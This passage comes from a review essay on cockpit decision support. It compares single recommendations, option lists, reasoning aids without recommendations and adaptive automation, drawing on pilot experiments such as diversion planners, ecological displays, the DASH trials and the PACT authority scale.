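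- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

Pilots could draw their own routes in all three versions. None started with a list of computer-generated routes to choose from, so the experiment tested the effect of a suggestion more than the effect of options.

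The most revealing case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The software treated the forecast as certain and, with its default limits, suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged. A western route was the better choice. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three in the request group and four in the automatic group. In groups this small, a gap as wide as one against four would occur by chance about three times in ten, so the numbers alone are weak evidence.

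Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, rather than simply accepting the suggestion. Several rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and accepted the eastern one by default. They showed no sign of considering what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

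Pilots benefit from some help in finding good routes, since those who planned unaided made other mistakes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

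On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, going north of a storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving north-east, and ten of the 30 pilots went south to be safer. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, and concluded that pilots need tools for creating and comparing their own alternatives. A direction would have imposed one route when experienced pilots disagreed about which was best. This is probably the study's best argument for options, because it would still apply if the computer's forecasts were perfect.

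Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should find the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and let the pilot choose. They expected this to make pilots look at the critical data, but they described it as speculation and did not test it.

### NASA's diversion planners

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, designed for pilots of damaged aircraft, lists possible runways, ranked by the combined risk of the flight there, the approach and the landing. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator test in which pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with the planner when the weather was very poor. But many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind, and those who made poor choices for this reason tended to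 crash. Ho and colleagues thought these pilots might have chosen differently if the list had made the risks clearer.

They tested this with 12 airline pilots, using slides that imitated the planner. The pilots rated and ranked several diversions in each of six scenarios, with three levels of explanation. The basic level gave the weather, the runway and the airport's facilities. The next added a risk rating, stated as the chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. The fullest also gave reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Trust rose with the amount of explanation, although only the difference between the basic and fullest levels was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the fullest level.

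In half of the scenarios, Ho and colleagues gave the pilots relevant information that the planner did not have, such as a medical emergency on board or a shattered windshield. They compared the pilots' rankings with the planner's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.67 when both had the same information and 0.26 when the pilots had more.

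Ho and colleagues also pooled the pilots' answers into one group ranking for each scenario. When the pilots had extra information, their individual rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the group's. That figure is somewhat inflated because each pilot's answers were part of the pool, but it suggests that the pilots were correcting the planner in similar ways. A list of options lets pilots make these corrections without starting again.

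The explanations may also have misled pilots. In the scenarios where the planner lacked information, agreement with its ranking was 0.20 at the basic level, 0.16 with a risk rating and 0.42 with reasons. Ho and colleagues suggested that the reasons might have been too convincing, so that pilots agreed when they should not have. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a good explanation of the factors a machine considered could distract pilots from those it left out.

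The planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, recommends one airport and runway and evaluates others on request. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested it with 12 airline pilots in a more realistic simulation in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. The pilots acted as ground operators and had to divert six aircraft in each scenario under time pressure, again with three levels of explanation. For three of the aircraft, the best diversion the planner could find had a probability of success between 0.8 and 1.0. For the other three, it was only 0.4 to 0.65. Success meant landing on the first attempt, so a failure would usually mean going around and trying again.

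Sadler and colleagues recorded how often the pilots looked into airports other than the recommended one:

| Best diversion available | Recommendation only | With risk rating | With rating and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Without a rating, the pilots searched equally often whether the risk was low or high. With one, they searched about half as often when the risk was low, but kept searching when it was high. The rate at which they checked the weather reports or approach charts behind the recommendation also fell, from 61–65% without a rating to 28–34% for low-risk diversions and 41–44% for high-risk ones. Giving reasons as well as a rating made little difference to how often the pilots searched or checked, although their trust was highest when they had both.

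The pilots accepted the recommendation for 79% to 95% of the low-risk aircraft and 73% to 86% of the high-risk ones. Agreement fell as risk rose, according to these figures and the paper's discussion of them, although a sentence in the results section states the opposite. Sadler and colleagues suggested that the pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but doubted that it had found the best airport.

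This supports offering options because it suggests that pilots will look for alternatives whenever the recommended course looks bad, whether or not the display makes it easy. According to the planner's calculations, there was no safer diversion to find. The pilots might have seen this at a glance if the display had shown the next two or three airports, with their ratings, beside the recommended one.

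The planner's list of main factors also left out whether an airport had services for the pilot's airline. Pilots put this near the top, along with distance, when asked what mattered in a real emergency. Two experts who tried the system before the experiment wanted to adjust the weight it gave each factor. Both points resemble the aircrew's 1994 request for information that matched their own criteria.

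### The DASH experiments

Until recently, a practical difficulty with options was that a person had to work them out. The US Air Force has been testing how much of this work software can do in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are battle managers, who plan and direct operations from control stations, so the results apply to cockpits only by analogy.

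The second experiment, in 2025, involved planning strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that not all of the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

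The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was as accurate as humans after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had many faults, as the third experiment found.

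In that September 2025 experiment, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley, people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

The gap between 48% and 97% probably overstates the machine's advantage in ordinary work, because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the scenarios also involved ships and electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages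 to read beforehand, and the company behind the best tool had reformatted them all for its software to use. The organisers also simulated the effects of weather by hand. Ohlund said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Jane Edwards, 2026) reports on a later experiment in the series in September 2026.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Fixing a draft plan is somewhat different from picking an option off a list, and it suits a control room better than a cockpit, where a pilot may have no time to fix anything.

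Whether several imperfect plans are better than one depends on whether the person can recognise a bad plan. Suppose a machine produces three plans, each with a 0.7 probability of being workable, and their faults are independent. The probability that at least one is workable is

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

A pilot who can always spot a faulty plan will therefore have a workable one about 97% of the time. If the pilot can't spot any faults, he or she is choosing blindly and will succeed 70% of the time, the same as with a single direction. Subtle errors of the kind Claude described bring the success rate closer to 70%.

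The faults may not be independent either. The planning software in the Cheyenne case treated the forecast as certain for every route it considered, so a longer list of routes could have repeated the mistake. The Cambridge organisers listed a related worry, that a system designed to think like the pilot might produce "two heads making the same mistakes". Options are most useful when they come from different assumptions, or when the pilot has evidence that the machine did not use.

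### What options cost in time

The most obvious objection is that comparing courses of action takes time. That objection still holds after the DASH results, but reading the options now takes much longer than generating them. In the second experiment, two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The machine therefore has to narrow them down, and whoever sets the rules for that makes part of the decision in advance.

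A list of three would take the same person 30 seconds, which is too long for collision avoidance but acceptable for a diversion or a change of route, where the crew usually has minutes. Sadler and colleagues' results also suggest that pilots under pressure use their time sensibly if they have a risk rating, since they searched for alternatives mostly when the recommended diversion was poor.

None of these studies measured whether pilots decide more slowly, or better, with several ready-made options than with one. Layton and colleagues compared a suggestion with no suggestion, Ho and colleagues set no time limit, and the pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study had to request alternatives one by one. The case for options in decisions that take minutes is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

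### When the first option acts as a direction

A more serious objection is that a ranked list may not give pilots a real choice. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports tests of three versions of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. Suggestions the computer made early in a person's own evaluation of a problem affected how they assessed the situation as well as which alternatives they favoured. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Leaving the final decision to a human is the usual safeguard against bad advice, but it is weaker if the advice has already shaped that person's view of the problem.

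On the Cheyenne flight, a second route on the screen did not help the pilots who rejected it for its turbulence, because they never checked the computer's route for turbulence.

Pilots can agree with a recommendation most of the time without deferring to it. In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, the recommended airport was always the safest by the planner's calculations, so a careful pilot would often have chosen it anyway. The Cheyenne case is more informative because the suggestion was poor. Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose something else.

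Designers can weaken the influence of the first option, though pilots may not like the result. Ho and colleagues listed diversions in random order so that pilots could not simply copy the planner's ranking. The pilots later asked for a ranked list, which would save them time but restore a clear first choice. Layton and colleagues proposed showing the best route of each kind, which keeps the list short without marking one route as best overall. They warned that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor. They also suggested that the computer alert pilots when a route passes too close to a developing problem, or withhold such routes.

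The experiments support giving pilots a short list of courses that differ in kind, showing the risk of each and applying the same criteria to all. In the Cheyenne case, a pilot could then have compared the chance of the two storms merging with the turbulence on the western route. How best to show such risks is a separate design problem. Some researchers have tested a diversion assistant that makes no recommendation, which avoids the influence of a first option altogether.

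## The case for supporting the pilot's own reasoning without recommendations

A list of options and a single direction both reach the pilot after the machine has done most of the reasoning. To check either, the pilot has to work backwards to the facts behind it. Supporters of the third position think the machine should help earlier, while the pilot is still forming a judgement.

Many airlines train pilots to make decisions in six steps, called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. A system that recommends an airport skips to the fourth step. The pilot can then accept the airport unchecked or go back through the first three steps to verify it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes earlier interviews in which professional pilots would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected reviewing every recommendation.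 They worried less about not seeing how the system worked than about it failing in a complex situation and adding to their work when they were already busy.

### A diversion assistant in three versions

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of help in a study of 32 professional pilots with a median of 2,500 flight hours, 30 of them first officers. Each pilot flew three scenarios alone in a simulated Airbus A320, with a diversion assistant on a tablet. Three groups of eight each used a different AI version of the assistant, and a fourth group of eight used a version without AI.

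All four versions had a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with the runways, the weather, the flying time and the fuel left on arrival. The AI was a fairly simple formula that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand. It scored each airport on several criteria and added up the scores, penalizing an airport more for falling short of a criterion than it rewarded one for exceeding it.

In one scenario, a passenger on a flight from Tenerife to Munich develops severe chest pains halfway between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and a doctor on board suspects a heart attack.

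With the recommendation version, the pilot sees nothing on the tablet until this happens. The pilot then selects the type of emergency, and the table appears with the highest-scoring airport, Casablanca, at the top. The table labels up to three airports as recommended. Yellow means that an airport barely meets a criterion, and red means that it fails one. The pilot can edit the criteria and watch the recommendations change.

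The continuous version already shows the table during normal flight. It lists the nearest airports first and highlights anything that could matter in most diversions, such as a wet runway. A pilot over the sea can see that Casablanca is the closest airport and plan to go there if something urgent happens. When the passenger falls ill, the pilot selects the emergency and the highlights adjust to it, with a black border around any new ones. After an engine failure, for example, the table might highlight a 16-knot crosswind that would not normally matter. Zhang and colleagues call these highlights local hints. This version never recommends an airport, and the nearest ones stay at the top unless the pilot sorts the table differently.

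The combined version looks the same as the continuous one until the emergency, when it recommends Casablanca. A pilot who has already settled on Casablanca can treat this as confirmation. A pilot with the recommendation version sees the same advice but has had less chance to prepare, so has more to check.

The continuous version is a status display, like the one in the icing experiment, because it leaves the response to the pilot. It lists airports but doesn't shortlist them or rank them by merit.

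### What the pilots chose, and how quickly

In the medical emergency, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The AI made no visible difference to the choice, since seven of the eight pilots without it also went to Casablanca. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Pilots with the plain table were about as fast as those with either recommendations or hints alone, because most of them simply checked the nearest airport.

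Another scenario began with an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, and 30 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the assistant's first recommendation. Compared with the plain table, recommendations saved an average of 85 seconds, hints 99 and the combination 119. The differences between the three AI versions could be due to chance, so there was no sign that recommendations saved more time than hints.

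The most informative scenario was a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closes Hamburg, and the assistant first recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. Many other pilots bound for Hamburg will also want to land there, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room. The assistant had no information about traffic, and Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

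| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Chose Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a poor recommendation made decisions worse, since the difference between six pilots with recommendations and one without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The evidence that hints were better than recommendations is much weaker. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one between six pilots with recommendations and four with hints would appear about six times in ten. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote that hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but groups of eight are too small to establish this.

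The hints also misled some pilots. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the hints highlighted this in red. Pilots with the plain table noticed the same information and dismissed it as unimportant. One pilot with the continuous version also knew the runway was acceptable, but said the red made Berlin look bad and drew attention to Hanover. A display can therefore influence a pilot's choice without recommending anything, through what it highlights and which airport it lists first.

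### What the pilots said

Thirty of the 32 pilots thought the main benefit was a quick overview of the information. Pilots at some airlines already fill in a similar table by hand, so even the plain version saved them work.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who used the combined version worried about how easily a crew might think "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". All the pilots accepted the hints, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense. One pilot who used the continuous version said it felt like "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me".

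A captain compared the problem to working with a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer will probably agree, and the crew loses the benefit of a second opinion. The captain therefore tries to let the other pilot speak first. Several pilots likewise wanted the assistant to show its recommendation only after they had reached their own decision.

The pilots were less interested in how the AI worked than in what its figures meant. Seventeen asked questions such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. They needed the answers to use the figures in their own reasoning, whether or not the system recommended anything.

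### Evidence for and against the pilot's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes a more general case against recommendations. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision seems right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. The paper reports that only three of more than 100 people surveyed at a talk preferred Bluster.

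Miller calls the approach modelled on Prudence *evaluative AI*. In the Hamburg case, a pilot might propose Hanover. The system would show that Hanover has good ground connections to Hamburg. If it had traffic data, it would also show that Hanover was filling up. The pilot could then ask about Berlin. The system may rule out unlikely options at the start, but the pilot decides which of the others to examine. By contrast, a system that explains its own recommendation usually gives reasons for that choice and against the rest. The NASA landing-planner studies suggested that such reasons can be too convincing.

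Miller thinks supporting pilots' own reasoning suits experts, who tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. He cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

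Outside aviation, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested evaluative AI in a controlled experiment. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations and relied less on wrong advice, though they were slightly more likely to under-use good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which discusses the experiment, reports that they took no more time to decide.

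Edwards's view that people combine evidence badly raises a problem for this approach, because evaluative AI leaves the combining to the pilot. The system in *From Evidence to Decision* used a measure called *weight of evidence*, which is normally the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In Edwards's poker-chip example, each red chip has a weight of about 0.85 and each blue chip about −0.85. The total for eight red and four blue is 3.4, which corresponds to the correct odds of about 30 to 1. Adding weights is easier than multiplying ratios, but a busy pilot may still get it wrong. The system could display the totals, but totals for several airports would amount to a ranking, with one option again at the top.

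Miller accepts that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, which people prefer to avoid. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes the same point. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions when there is time to explore, and concedes that Bluster can be useful when time is short. Zhang and colleagues add that evaluative AI fits problems such as medical diagnosis, where the main difficulty is weighing several hypotheses. They think the main difficulty in a diversion is gathering the information.

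### Displays that show what the aircraft can do

*Ecological* displays support the pilot's own reasoning by showing the limits within which the pilot has to find a solution. A map of the aircraft's fuel range is a simple example. The name comes from ecological psychology, which holds that people look for what their surroundings allow them to do.

In *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, Reitsma (2025) explains why supporting a pilot's own reasoning can be better than giving an instruction. "Turn right to avoid a thundercloud" works most of the time, but not if there is a mountain on the right. Nobody can write a procedure for every combination of cloud, terrain and equipment failure, but a pilot who can see all the limits together can work out a route that no procedure covers.

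Reitsma, at Delft University of Technology, designed a set of these displays for flight decks with fewer pilots than today's. A map shows hazardous airspace and the condition of each airport. A side view shows the terrain ahead and the altitudes the aircraft can reach, so a loss of engine power would visibly reduce the space available. A third display plots time against distance to show the effect of flying faster or slower. Another lists the functions the aircraft has lost or is close to losing, where a conventional display might show only that a component has failed. Reitsma left out recommended routes so that pilots would stay involved in planning.

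Reitsma tested the displays in a simulator with 32 Dutch airline pilots, 22 of them captains. Each pilot faced four scenarios, two with the new displays and two with a modernised Boeing 737 flight deck. Reitsma called a decision informed only if the pilot understood all the main factors in the scenario, whichever airport the pilot chose. He excluded 11 of the 128 runs because of errors or software faults.

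| Scenario | Informed decisions, conventional displays | Informed decisions, new displays |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo fire | 7 of 14 | 11 of 15 |
| Leak of hot air from an engine | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Loss of hydraulics and anti-skid braking | 1 of 14 | 3 of 16 |
| Electrical failure | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 12 of 57 | 29 of 60 |

Much of the improvement came from making information easier to understand, as the hot-air leak shows. The leak disabled the system that keeps ice off the wings, so the pilots had to avoid icing. A coded text message reported severe icing north of latitude 46° within one region of airspace. Only three of the 14 pilots with conventional displays worked out the affected area correctly. Others overlooked the region's boundary and thought the icing extended to the alternative airport, which was outside that region. The new map showed the affected area directly,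 and 12 of 14 pilots understood it.

This experiment provides stronger evidence than the diversion study, but for a slightly different claim. It shows that ecological displays can improve on scattered text and tables. It does not show that they are better than recommendations, because the conventional displays did not recommend airports either. Even with the ecological displays, pilots made fully informed decisions in slightly fewer than half of the runs.

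Reitsma also found that pilots could trust the displays too much. One pilot ruled out an airport because of its colour on the display, without finding out what was wrong with it. In the hydraulic scenario, seven pilots accepted the displayed landing distance without checking it. The red highlights caused the same problems in the Hamburg scenario, even though neither display told the pilot where to go.

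### Attention beforehand and time afterwards

Support during normal flight is useful only if pilots look at it before anything has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that pilots already keep track of the weather and nearby airports so that they have a plan B. A continuously updated table should make that easier. But their scenarios started only a couple of minutes before the emergency, and the pilots knew they were taking part in a study of diversions. The study therefore did not test whether a pilot would still consult the table after several uneventful hours, or what other tasks the pilot might neglect while consulting it.

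Recommendations may have a similar problem. Zhang and Reicherts report that people came to rely too much on a recommending AI as they used it more, even when their sessions were short and spread over a longer period. They argue that people are less likely to lose interest if the task still needs their own contribution. This is plausible, but testing it in a cockpit would require a study of regular use over months.

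Pilots can also prepare for the wrong emergency. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier understanding of the situation was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, most had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination. Zhang and colleagues accept that after such disruptions, pilots tended to start from the recommendation again.

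In a sudden emergency, even a good overview may take too long to use. Reitsma found no significant difference in total time in three of his scenarios, but in the electrical failure, pilots with the new displays took about six minutes longer and reported a higher workload. This was partly because they completed more checklists, an average of 12.4 compared with seven. They also knew about more hazards and had to take them into account. Reitsma mentions a student with no flying experience who tried the displays and decided in a split second from the colours alone.

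A slower decision may be worthwhile if it is better informed, and Reitsma's pilots had as much time as they wanted. But a pilot whose aircraft is on fire or about to hit another has little time, so Miller's concession about limited time applies. Nothing in these studies supports replacing a collision-avoidance direction with a display for the pilot to think about.

For decisions that take minutes, the most promising approach is to support the pilot's reasoning first and add a recommendation later, as the combined version did. Later work outside aviation suggests timing matters. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which people chose investments with one of two AI tools. One recommended funds, while the other asked for the person's own plan and then commented on it. People using the commenting tool diversified their investments slightly better and made fewer trades, but people found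 the recommendations more practical and a better source of new ideas. Preferences were evenly split. Writing out a plan also takes effort that a pilot may not be able to spare in an emergency.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) draws on the earlier research with pilots to argue that designers should consider how each piece of AI information enters an expert's reasoning, instead of treating AI only as a second opinion. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to help is when someone has a rough idea of what to do but is still weighing it up. A recommendation before then may prevent the person from forming a plan, and comments after the person has settled on one may have little effect. Over the sea from Tenerife, pilots with the combined version could form a rough plan before the passenger fell ill, then compare it with the recommendation.

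## The case for changing the form of advice with the situation

The combined diversion assistant showed pilots a table during cruise and made a recommendation only once something had gone wrong. People who hold the fourth position would extend this approach to the whole flight. They think the system should switch between giving information, offering options, giving a direction and acting on its own as time, workload and danger change.

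A fighter pilot on a low-level attack may have minutes to compare routes on the way in, but only seconds to turn away once a missile radar locks on. If the pilot blacks out in the turn, advice is useless and only the aircraft can fly the recovery. Any single form of advice will therefore be wrong for part of the sortie. Most people would accept this but disagree about how to handle the switching, because someone has to decide when the situation has changed enough, and the pilot has to know which arrangement currently applies.

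### The Pilot's Associate and its principles

At the 1990 workshop, whose proceedings Taylor and Reising co-edited, Carl Lizza and Douglas Rouse of the US Air Force and two colleagues from the company Search Technology said the Pilot's Associate should take on tasks according to the pilot's workload, within permissions the pilot had given. The pilot would give these permissions on the ground, using a program called the Mission Support Tool.

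In their "principles of interaction", Lizza and colleagues put the pilot in charge and have the machine monitor the pilot, rather than the reverse. The machine must behave predictably and report any event that the pilot has marked as important. The pilot can approve or reject its plans before the mission, with a quick response in flight, or by acting in a way that fits or contradicts them. The pilot can also ignore a plan, and must be able to predict the result.

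Another principle is that controlling the machine must take less effort than the machine saves. This gives designers a rough test for choosing a form of advice. Suppose a pilot would need 40 seconds to work out a new route alone. A list of three routes passes if the pilot can read it and choose in 30 seconds. If the situation is simpler and the pilot would need only 20 seconds alone, the same list fails, but a single route that takes five seconds to check passes. The test doesn't measure the quality of the decision, so a list might still be worth the extra time if it led to a much better route.

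Lizza and colleagues noted that if an assistant kept changing its share of the work, the pilot would "not necessarily know who is responsible for what actions" at a given moment. They asked whether this confusion was tolerable but left the answer to later tests, because their software still ran about six times slower than real time.

By 1994 the Search Technology team had found another difficulty, which John Zenyuh and colleagues described in Taylor and Reising's Cambridge proceedings. The principles that pilots proposed in interviews referred to high workload, stress or innovative flying, which a computer cannot observe directly, and psychological models of the pilot had not solved this. The pilots also said they would more readily accept a machine whose behaviour depended on things they could see themselves. Zenyuh and colleagues therefore replaced general rules with specific ones. For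 example, "Reduce workload" became a rule that the landing gear should be down on final approach. The system alerts the pilot if the gear is still up, whatever the reason.

Their prototype, the Hazard Monitor, applied such rules in steps. One of its tasks was to check that the crew had reset their altimeters at the altitude where pilots change between local and standard air pressure (18,000 feet in the United States). It could watch silently, draw attention to the setting or warn the crew, and it might step in at 500 feet above and below that altitude. The form of the help changed during the climb or descent, but at altitudes the crew could read off an instrument.

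### The Copilote Electronique

The French designers let the content of the advice vary but kept the machine's authority fixed. At the 1990 workshop, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux wrote that the Copilote Electronique would only propose decisions or present information, never make a decision itself.

The design was based on four years of studying pilots on fast, low-level missions. These pilots returned to short-term flying tasks every 20 to 30 seconds and could think about navigation or tactics only when the aircraft was stable, so any advice would have to fit between those tasks. Near the target, all of them left the planned route because of a radar threat. The navigation system still showed the direct heading to the target, which had been useful for most of the flight but was now bad advice because it took no account of tactics. Experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds while they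 returned to the planned approach, but novices, who most needed help, followed it.

Amalberti and Champigneux concluded that the machine's proposals should suit the pilot's experience as well as the flight. Novices need reasoning close to their own, even if the machine could calculate something better. Thierry Joubert and colleagues similarly wrote at Cambridge in 1994 that there was no point in pursuing the best possible answer if the pilot lacked the time to understand it. They planned to offer a small choice of actions and have the machine examine all the consequences of the pilot's choice before carrying it out. The project was then starting a three-year phase of ground simulation for a future version of the Rafale fighter, so nobody had yet tested these design rules in combat flying.

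### Who makes the switch

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich distinguishes *adaptable* automation, which a person adjusts, from *adaptive* automation, which adjusts itself to the pilot's mental state. The Pilot's Associate programme tried something close to each. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) describes one approach in which the crew defined before the mission what the machine would do in each phase, and another that used a live estimate of the pilot's workload to propose changes, which the pilot could refuse.

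Raeth, who had led Group 6 at Cambridge, and Reising thought that a fixed plan was a good baseline but could not handle unforeseen events. They also wanted to move away from "mother may I" systems, which ask permission for everything. They built a model that predicts how much work a pilot will be willing to hand over, based on the machine's recent faults, the danger and the pilot's experience. The model is partly guesswork, because Raeth and Reising added danger and a longer memory of faults in the belief that combat required them. In the experiments behind the model, trust depended on only the most recent step.

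Letting the pilot make the switch has an advantage, since a pilot who has just changed the setting knows what it is. But switching takes attention when the pilot has least to spare, and people may not use the switch as designers expect. Victor Riley studied this in four experiments, two with students and two with airline pilots, which are summarized in Taylor and Reising's Cambridge volume. Participants played a simple computer game in which they had two tasks and could hand one to the machine. The machine's reliability and the complexity of the task affected how much people relied on the automation, but workload did not. When the automation failed, the students soon stopped using it, but more than a third of the airline pilots in one experiment left it on throughout the failures.

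If that holds in a cockpit, pilots will not reliably ask for more help when they are busy or for less when the help is bad. This is a reason to let the AI switch between options and directions itself, provided that it switches at the right times and the pilot notices when it doesn't.

### Help that fails without anyone noticing

In an experiment reported at Cambridge, Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh tested whether people notice when a computer changes how much of their work it does. Twelve staff of Britain's Defence Research Agency, none of them aircrew, did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, corrected any of four gauges that drifted, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two main tanks at a set level. The joystick task was always manual. The computer could do none, part or all of the work on the gauges and fuel, and it alone controlled when its share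 changed.

Each person went through four five-minute scenarios in which the workload rose steadily. In two, the help increased with the workload until one task was partly automated and the other fully automated. The other two began the same way, but shortly after the busiest period started, the computer announced that it was about to automate a task fully and instead handed the whole task back. Taylor and colleagues had warned participants that the computer's judgement was imperfect and that they might have to make up for it.

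Only three of the 12 participants noticed that the computer had announced full automation and then failed to provide it. The others did the extra work themselves. Their performance showed no clear pattern of harm, and fuel control was worst in one of the scenarios where the automation worked properly. Trust averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale and was not significantly lower after the failures.

Taylor and colleagues thought people had trouble telling whether a task had become harder because of outside events or because the computer was doing less. Both appeared on the same screen as more things to do. As long as people kept up, they probably blamed themselves for any lapses. A commander looking at the results might then trust the person and machine together more than they deserved, because the person's effort hid the machine's faults.

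The experiment was small and the stakes were low. Three of the 12 participants noticed the changes, so the true share of people who would notice could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, and a pilot in a real aircraft might watch the machine more closely. Taylor and colleagues also suspected that the screen was poorly designed for showing such changes. Performance did not measurably drop, but this is weak evidence that the failures were harmless, because an experiment with 12 people in five-minute runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

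If a machine switches between forms of advice by itself, a pilot may misread its silence. A pilot who is used to hearing directions when a threat appears may assume there is no threat, when the machine has actually switched to a mode in which it waits for a question. Taylor and colleagues recommended that a machine confirm that the operator is willing and ready before handing over a task, and that it show its plans in pictures or dialogue, since a small label might not be enough.

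They also endorsed what designers called the First Law of Adaptive Aiding, that computers may take tasks from people but not give tasks to them. This rule protects pilots from surprises, but their skill at checking the automation fades if they never get a task back. Other research had found that people who regularly got a task back for short periods were better at spotting failures in the automation.

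### Agreeing the machine's authority task by task

The British Cognitive Cockpit project, which finished shortly before 2002, tried to let the machine change how much it did without surprising the pilot. Taylor, Brown and Dickson explain in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that the pilot makes a "contract" with the machine for each task before the flight, stating how much the machine may do and what can change that. The contract uses a scale called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). The table applies the scale to the release of chaff, clouds of reflective material that confuse a missile's radar.

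| Level | What the machine may do | Releasing chaff |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Commanded | Nothing | The pilot decides and releases it |
| 1. At call | Advise if asked | The pilot asks whether to release it, then does so |
| 2. Advisory | Advise | The machine recommends it and the pilot releases it |
| 3. In support | Advise, and act if the pilot agrees | The machine recommends it and releases it once the pilot accepts |
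| 4. Direct support | Act unless the pilot stops it | The machine announces the release and goes ahead unless the pilot cancels |
| 5. Automatic | Act, though the pilot can interrupt | The machine releases it |

The largest step for a busy pilot is from level 3 to level 4, because if the pilot says nothing, the system releases chaff at level 4 but not at level 3. Level 4 is better if a missed release could lose the aircraft, and level 3 is better if chaff is scarce and false alarms are common.

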